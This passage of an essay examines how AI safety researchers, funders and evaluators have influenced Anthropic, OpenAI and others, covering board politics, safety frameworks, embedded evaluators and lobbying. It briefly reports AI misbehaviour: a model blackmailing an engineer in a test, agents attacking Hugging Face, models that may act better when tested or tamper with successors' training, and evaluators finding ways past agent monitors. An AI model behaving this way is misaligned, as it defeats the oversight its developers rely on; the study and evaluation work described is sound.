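Safety researchers have changed how companies build AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Christiano and Leike, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. They wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make its models follow instructions, and most of the industry adopted it. But the method made the models much more useful to customers, so even a company that didn't care about safety would have wanted it.

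A safeguard that hurts the company's business is a better test. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the first of its models to need them, because safety testers had found that it might help novices build bioweapons. Amodei says the strict biological filters on Anthropic's models have been "very painful" for the business.

The same release showed that staff have limited power even when they apply a rule strictly, because the company's leaders can rewrite it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the company's policy gave general thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

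Leaders also decide how much computing power safety work gets, and OpenAI's superalignment team had trouble getting enough. Staff have had more success influencing companies' public positions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter of July 2026, though the signatories asked nothing of either company.

A researcher also has less influence than their list of projects would suggest, because the company would usually have hired someone else to do the same work. Their influence depends on how differently that person would have acted. The difference could be large on a small team that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it is probably small for one of hundreds of engineers.

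Staff are most powerful when they threaten to leave together. OpenAI's employees did this in November 2023, but they did it to bring back the chief executive the board had just removed.

### The OpenAI board seat

Safety advocates had a say on that board partly because of a grant. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy expected the grant's main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work it funded. OpenAI didn't badly need another $10 million a year, since its founders had already announced $1 billion in pledges.

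The grant announcement disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Karnofsky could question OpenAI's executives and vote on its largest decisions. In 2019, while he was on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He may have improved decisions in private, but it is hard to name one that OpenAI would have made differently without him. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

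On 17 November 2023 Toner and three of the other five directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the formal authority to do this, because a non-profit board controlled the company and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had reportedly committed about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted against Altman, signed the letter too. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and her ally Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

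The directors who fired Altman were not trying to slow AI down. OpenAI's next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. By OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the directors acted because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. So the episode tested whether directors could hold an executive to account, a power they would need before they could order a slowdown.

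Boards may be stronger than the failed attempt to remove Altman suggests. The directors explained themselves badly, and a board with a clear public case and a successor whom the staff trusted might have won. But an order to slow down would have threatened the employees' shares and Microsoft's investment even more directly than Altman's removal did. Open Philanthropy's grant came with a board seat and a formal vote, but by 2023 OpenAI no longer depended on Open Philanthropy's support. It depended on Microsoft's money and its employees' work.

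Anthropic tried to design a sturdier structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees hold no shares in the company and were eventually to choose most of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and trustees who tried to stop a profitable project would still depend on the company's employees and investors. Nobody knows whether they would succeed in a dispute like the one OpenAI's directors lost.

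OpenAI's board again includes someone from the AI safety community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies Christiano as a current director. Speaking for himself, he said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. OpenAI made several cautious decisions in the autumn of 2026, including shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but no public evidence shows that he was behind any of them.

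### Job candidates and the race to the top

A company can also influence rivals that have never let a safety advocate through the door. Amodei's race to the top is supposed to work through competition for staff, customers and good publicity. In the November essay that Mowshowitz discusses, he explains how it works in recruitment:

1. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, which he calls X.
2. A candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic partly because of X.
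3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. After a few candidates have done so, "almost without fail", other companies take much more interest in X.

He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is believable, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But it is one executive's account of his own strategy, and a company can become more interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite X because Anthropic likes hearing it, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The mechanism should work best for practices that are easy to copy. A rival might publish a safety policy to win over a few good researchers, but it is unlikely to delay a flagship model for them.

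### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best-known practice that has spread this way. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By February 2025, a list in METR's *Updates* also included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company.

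Anthropic published the first such policy, but others were also promoting the idea. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own description of these policies a week later and explained why it found them promising. The British government asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. In October, before the summit, OpenAI announced a team to write what became its framework. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks.

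Anthropic therefore probably got its rivals to act some months sooner and influenced what they wrote. They would probably have written frameworks eventually without it, because METR had the idea and governments were asking for something similar. The case for Anthropic's influence is strongest for OpenAI, which published three months later, and weaker for Google DeepMind, which took eight months and had a summit approaching.

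State laws then made part of the practice compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish any substantial change to it, with their reasons, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety plans. These laws were easier to pass because companies were already doing much of what the laws require.

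In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53 and argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Its support probably helped, since legislators could point to a leading company that thought the rules were workable. But it endorsed SB 53 publicly on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature passed it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, had been trying to regulate frontier AI since early 2024. The governor vetoed his first, tougher bill, SB 1047, which Anthropic had asked him to weaken before giving it lukewarm support. California might well have passed SB 53 without Anthropic, though perhaps in a weaker form.

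A law of this kind makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework, but each company still writes its own, so the framework may not be demanding.

Weaker practices can spread too. Anthropic added its exception for rivals with weaker safeguards in October 2024, and six months later OpenAI reserved a similar right in its own framework. OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, since both companies faced the same competition. But if timing is enough to credit Anthropic with the spread of frameworks, it is also enough to hold Anthropic responsible for the spread of exceptions.

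Rivals also didn't reliably copy Anthropic's openness. In spring 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. According to Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Anthropic then published 120 pages on Claude Opus 4, including a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer, and faced a backlash on social media. The article suggests the backlash could make other companies less open.

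### The objection that both races speed up

The recruitment mechanism gives some support to Mowshowitz's objection that rivals follow Anthropic both in adopting safer practices and in racing towards superintelligence. A rival worries about candidates' preferences only if it is losing good people to Anthropic, which attracts them largely by having strong models and plenty of money. The success that leads rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices therefore also pushes them to build better models faster.

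It is hard to tell how much faster Anthropic has made the race. OpenAI and Google would be racing each other even if Anthropic had never existed, so Anthropic can't be responsible for the whole race. But by 2026 it was one of the leaders.

If Mowshowitz is also right that Anthropic's "top" is far too low, every company would fall short of what safety requires even if the strategy fully succeeded. The history of frameworks partly supports this worry, since rivals mostly copied documents and tests.

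The agreement on embedded evaluators is better evidence for Amodei's view than the spread of frameworks, because Altman made his promise in direct response to Amodei's. But OpenAI then delivered something considerably weaker.

### What embedded evaluators were promised

Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the non-profit Apollo Research, argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst dangers. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time a misaligned model could escape control or tamper with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. And a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. OpenAI's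 agents attacked Hugging Face during development, so the paper concludes that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem.

Amodei's September pledge was meant to fill this gap. Evaluators would check the company's safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The pledge did not give evaluators the power to stop training or a release.

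The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* relays a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A source said that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-member team from METR had started work.

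*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether its models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

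| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Office, company hardware and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, code, training data, monitoring records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Independence | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment | OpenAI chose all four; Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
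| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may criticise publicly | Apollo Research will publish two reports; OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Power to stop training or a release | None announced | None announced |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to the September pledge. The ban on seeing model architecture is a real gap, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors, so the embedded team does not share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

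Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, the only organisation at the highest of the company's three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is at the lowest level and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

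Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the agreements don't meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. A warning from an employee who objects from inside could reach the assessors but not the public. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

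### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its team started working inside the company. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not "adequately" support this conclusion. The risk could still have been low, but a company that relies on a weak argument to decide whether to proceed may later misjudge a dangerous model.

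The criticism had some effect. METR (2026) issued an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. This is one of the few cases where a partner's criticism can be linked to a specific change, although the change was to a document rather than to the model or its release.

The August risk report led to two further reviews. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes to the review after hearing from the company but did not change its conclusions.

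For the second, which went much deeper, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But the researchers thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, they also found that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

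METR's estimate that the rate of progress had roughly doubled was uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further than her employer's review and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework.

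Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the danger worse.

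His second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would work against a slowdown. But it also matches Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which redactions each reason justified. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI soon published richer data about its own research and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. That suggests a company can disclose more than Anthropic allowed, though OpenAI may have found its data easier to publish because the result was reassuring.

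There is no public evidence that METR's work affected Anthropic's decision to delay training for six weeks. Anthropic disclosed the delay 25 days after METR's review, and METR's warning of further acceleration is the kind of evidence that should lead a careful company to delay, but Anthropic gave its own reasons for the decision.

METR's tests of the companies' monitoring systems had a more practical use, because the companies could then fix weaknesses that their own staff had missed. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that watch Anthropic's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later tried the same at OpenAI and also succeeded.

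### Evaluators who depend on the companies they judge

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges compares METR to an accountant, who would normally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people under audit. METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a building shared with some of those employees.

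METR has also agreed to assess OpenAI, and Cotra, a METR employee, is married to Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. During the 11-week project, one of METR's authors received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. Under METR's updated rules, someone in that position would have to withdraw from the work.

METR is more financially independent. It relies on donations, had recently secured commitments of about $71 million, and said that none of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time of the assessment. It doesn't accept payment for evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* notes that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them.

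The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is a harder case. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses, a standard Accenture would not meet.

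METR's published work counters part of the objection. METR said that one risk report didn't support its conclusion and that another understated how fast Anthropic was accelerating, which an organisation that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. METR's dependence is clearer in the fact that Anthropic controls what it can see and what evidence it can publish.

The lack of authority is a bigger problem than the friendships. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish its criticism or leave. Leaving would embarrass Anthropic, but METR would lose its access inside the company, and Anthropic could continue training.

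## How association with the safety community can help a company compete

When METR criticises Anthropic in public, customers and legislators also learn that Anthropic gives its critics access. That improves the company's reputation, which brings money, recruits and political influence that help it build models faster. Safety-washing, which can be unintentional, means using safety language or safety work to gain a reputation that a company's conduct doesn't support. But a reputation that a company fully deserves can speed up the race just as much.

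To blame the AI safety community's approval for speeding up the race, critics have to show that it gave a company something it would otherwise have lacked, and that the company used this to build more capable models sooner. Two critics tried to show this at length in 2025. Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with the training programme AI Safety Camp, describes Anthropic's founders as, in effect, "moderate accelerationists", and says openly that he is arguing one side. Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, argues that Anthropic is untrustworthy and asks its staff to demand stronger governance or stop working on general capabilities.

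### Money from people who feared AI

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. The investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who were both worried about AI risk. About a year later, Anthropic raised another $580 million, including $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then a leading donor to effective altruist causes.

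Ellen thinks Anthropic would have had a harder start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that the community should have agreed not to help start another such company. Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative histories he can imagine, ordinary venture capitalists fund Anthropic, as they did other companies founded by people from OpenAI. Ellen accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway, so the money itself was probably not decisive.

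Safety-minded investors may also have given Anthropic freedom from commercial pressure and credibility with recruits. Tallinn believes the founders didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to heavily influence their early strategy. If he is right, his money may have slowed Anthropic down at first, because the company could keep its first Claude model for research in 2022 without investors demanding a product. Tallinn thinks it plausible but unclear that his name reassured early recruits. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest, mainly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans. He also feared that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn also worried about signalling approval, but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest.

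Tallinn also spends his profits on AI safety. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives much of his money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He admits that this plan works badly if dangerous AI arrives before he can sell his shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should ease that problem, but donors who own Anthropic shares still have an awkward incentive, because the better Anthropic does in the race, the more they can give to safety work.

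### What early supporters thought Anthropic had promised

Samin's most serious charge is that people supported Anthropic because its leaders had given them a false idea of its plans. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". After talking to Amodei, Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, had the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones.

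In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's pitch to new investors, in which the company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best AI at the time. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it claimed to be pushing the boundaries of what AI could do. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority for a time but never a commitment.

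Several people remember much the same thing, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, though Gwern gave his account only after Moskovitz's was circulating. Anthropic gave up its earlier restraint, and Samin found no announcement of the change. Nobody outside the conversations can tell whether Amodei broke a promise, spoke imprecisely, or changed his mind. Whichever it was, people gave Anthropic money and goodwill partly in return for restraint that didn't last.

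### Recruits

The non-profit 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and for years pointed engineers towards AI companies. In February 2024 a staff member wrote that working at a leading AI lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a non-safety role, because of the skills and contacts it would give them. Ellen complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic among jobs "handpicked" to tackle the world's most pressing problems. It removed one of the jobs he had flagged.

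After OpenAI's superalignment team broke up in 2024, the job board's manager limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. He said that a listing was not an endorsement, and that protecting models from theft was good for the world even at a reckless company. Critics answered that readers who trusted the board would treat a listing as an endorsement whatever he intended. The security work probably was valuable, but those readers probably did take the listings as endorsements.

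In a longer review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024), 80,000 Hours answers "it's complicated". It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in marketing, fundraising and operations, speed up progress towards AI that transforms the world. It advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. It is much more positive about alignment, security and safety-policy roles, where it expects the reduction in risk to outweigh the acceleration in many cases.

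People often defend taking non-safety jobs at AI companies by saying that someone else would do the work anyway, a defence 80,000 Hours finds weak. A company offers a job to the person it expects to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that good candidates are scarce. The defence would also apply to safety researchers, who do less good if someone else would have done their work.

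Current practice is much stricter than the old complaints suggest. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours warned on its job board that frontier companies were "gambling with our future". It told readers to take a safety role at one only if they had a confident case for its impact and had tested that case on other people. It recommended only Anthropic's safety and security jobs. On 26 August it listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security. The policy jobs are the most doubtful, because the people who hold them help write the rules for their own employer.

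The job board has also become more focused on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours wants to move experienced people into work on the dangers of AI, and some of them may join the companies.

A company's safety reputation can attract engineers even if no adviser sends them. Samin says that Anthropic's mission draws staff away from rivals and keeps them, and that the company has told investors its talent lets it match OpenAI at a tenth of the cost. Amodei's account of the race to the top partly supports this. If candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, those practices also help it hire people who make its models more capable. Nobody has published figures on how many of these people joined because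 researchers they respected already worked there.

### Alignment research that sells

OpenAI and DeepMind researchers first tried reinforcement learning from human feedback on a simulated robot that did backflips. The method later made chatbots worth paying for, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes another way safety work led to bigger models. Amodei, who oversaw safety teams at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it, and the early ones were too weak. To build GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei replied that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but not release the result immediately,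 to give itself time to make the model safe. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook started asking their bosses for the resources to build something similar.

Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and he thinks that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. It is well documented that several of Anthropic's future founders helped write the papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale. Ellen's guess about timing rests on Hao's view that no other company would have spent so much on the idea before ChatGPT proved it could sell. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that Hao was an unreliable source on the company and that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, but said he had no time to go into detail.

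Ellen also calls the safety gains superficial, since customers and regulators would have forced any company to train its chatbot to behave. But if so, the safety researchers' method, or something like it, was coming anyway, which weakens his own case. Their work would then have brought about both the harm and the benefit sooner, and the dispute is about how much sooner.

Defenders of alignment research answer that it makes models safer as well as more useful. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of it reduces risk overall, though experts disagree sharply about which projects do. Christiano offered a different defence, the hardware overhang argument. If AI had progressed more slowly, chips would have kept improving, and someone could later have used them to make a sudden and more dangerous jump. He guessed that this danger outweighed the benefit of all the extra safety work a slower field would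 have had time for. Ellen replies that buying more chips causes manufacturers to make more. This is a good objection to any company that makes Christiano's argument while paying for new chip factories and data centres.

Some safety projects help the business much more than others. Teaching a model to follow instructions helps sell subscriptions. Filtering out biological questions annoys some customers, and few people buy a chatbot because researchers have checked whether it deceives its developers. Staff who worry about speeding up the race can contribute less to it by choosing work that the company wouldn't pay for if it cared only about sales.

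### Who decides what counts as reasonable

A company with a reputation for safety also influences how far legislators think they can go. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI start-up Conjecture, and a co-author who signed himself Gabe had been telling politicians, investors and others that progress towards human-level AI should stop, and they kept hearing that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Writing in 2023, they blamed people who privately thought a stop would be best but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies because these seemed achievable. They said Amodei used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center called its own version of such a policy a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

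Even the name of these policies may have made people who want to stop scaling seem to be against responsibility. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that "responsible scaling" presupposes that a company can scale responsibly and should normally keep scaling.

Leahy and Gabe call this kind of tactical silence lying. Several readers thought that went too far. One pointed out that a campaigner can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and ask for $15 without lying. Another asked whether most of the people accused believed that all progress should stop. Christiano, whom Leahy and Gabe accused of the "loudest silence", wrote that even very good company policies would leave some risk, and that a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce it further. He supported the policies because he thought they made effective regulation more likely. California's SB 53 partly supports his view, since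 it turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. But the law is modest, and nobody can tell whether a tougher one could have passed if the companies had never offered an alternative.

A clearer case of influence is SB 1047, the tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm, and to make companies liable after a catastrophe instead. By Samin's count, the legislators met five of its nine requests in full and three in part. Anthropic then wrote a mildly favourable letter but never formally supported the bill. Samin infers that Anthropic was trying to kill the bill, but its conduct is also consistent with wanting a weaker law. He concedes that the letter did some good, because it undercut opponents who predicted disaster for the industry.

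### The dispute over New York's RAISE bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required the developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, said publicly that the company still had several concerns:

- Some key definitions were so broad or unclear that companies would struggle to know how to comply.
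- A company might get no chance to correct its safety plan before the state took action.
- Companies would have 72 hours to report a loosely defined "safety incident", so they might file needless reports that distracted from serious problems.
- The state could apparently impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

He would have preferred one rule for the whole country, and he wanted state bills to stick to transparency.

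Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, answered that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for their frontier models. He said that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations, that financial firms already must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that the first report could be short. He thought an automatic chance to correct a violation would leave the law "effectively toothless".

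Samin calls Clark's remark about smaller companies a lie. The $100 million threshold was in the bill, so the remark was at least misleading, unless Clark meant companies smaller than OpenAI or Google that still spent that much. A head of policy would normally know about the threshold, but Samin has no direct evidence of what Clark was thinking. Clark's other concerns are ordinary complaints about drafting, which a company that wanted a good law could honestly make.

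Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the Act in December 2025 with much lower maximum fines, and Anthropic now counts it among the laws it supports. Much of the technology industry had lobbied against the bill, so it is unclear how many of the changes were due to Anthropic. Its objections probably had more influence than those of companies that oppose nearly all regulation, because a legislator may conclude that a bill has gone too far if even a company known for caution dislikes it. Its support is more valuable for the same reason. Samin also says, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic's representatives privately opposed compulsory safety frameworks in Europe, though outsiders can't check that claim.

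### "Frame control"

In a September 2026 essay, another critic extends the complaint to how the community talks about the companies. The critic accuses the companies of "frame control", meaning that they decide how their safety reports present the evidence, much as they decide what outside evaluators may examine. Safety researchers know the companies' staff as decent and competent people, so they respond with polite requests for clarification. The critic thinks this leniency gives the companies political cover, and wants the community to stop giving them credit for essays, petitions and promises.

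Parts of this are well documented. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The author also imagines chief executives who privately believe that their own path to superintelligence is the safest and will therefore use any tactic to win, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

One of the essay's forecasts already looks too pessimistic. The essay gives a 10 per cent chance that, within a year, any leading company would give up its right to approve what evaluators publish. A few weeks later, Anthropic agreed to let METR publish without its approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio still needs permission, so Anthropic has only partly given up that right.

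### Exxon and Greenpeace

People in this debate often ask why the AI safety community doesn't treat AI companies as climate campaigners treat oil companies. Alexander addressed the question in the 2022 essay in which he imagined Exxon and Greenpeace as parts of one "fossil fuel community". He considered legal forms of hostility, such as glaring at friends who take jobs building more powerful AI, or campaigning for regulation that would hamstring the industry as it has hamstrung nuclear power in America. He judged the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

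Alexander illustrated his argument against shaming campaigns with invented dates: OpenAI would build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. A campaign that stopped only the companies that respond to shaming would gain four years, but Facebook, whose leader dismissed the danger, would then get there first. Alexander noted that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, and that thirty extra years could transform alignment research. So his conclusion depends on how far behind the less careful companies are, and on how much less careful they would be. In a later online debate, one commenter guessed that the world would gain five to ten years if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped.

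Alexander also feared that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. That looks less likely now, since most of the researchers in Grace's survey wanted safety work to have higher priority.

The comparison with oil is weak. People worried about AI safety founded some AI companies, whereas environmentalists didn't found Exxon. Many safety researchers also need access to the companies' models, while climate scientists can study warming without Exxon's help. The harm differs too, because each barrel of oil adds a little to it, but a single company that lost control of a superintelligent system could cause the whole catastrophe. It therefore matters more who builds such a system, but helping anyone build one is also harder to justify.

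### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers firmer evidence of what a reputation for safety can hide. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared public anger and tougher regulation. A few years later their trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years the program didn't require outside checks on whether members complied, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

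*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. It used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 facilities had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry. Companies in the programme tended to be dirtier than others in their sector, and after it began they improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, companies with poor records could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) found that members' plants increased their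 toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants.

These studies measured companies' self-reported emissions, so they provide little evidence on whether the programme prevented accidents like Bhopal. Some good practices may also have spread to non-members, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. The association later required outside certification, and the results don't cover that stricter version.

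A safety framework that nobody checks looks a lot like early Responsible Care. But some AI companies now let outsiders evaluate them, and California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. AI companies also get much of their credibility from independent researchers, who can withdraw it, whereas the chemical companies gave themselves the Responsible Care label. However, an undeserved reputation could last longer in AI, because regulators could count a chemical plant's emissions every year, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI company has come to catastrophe.

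### The climate alliance

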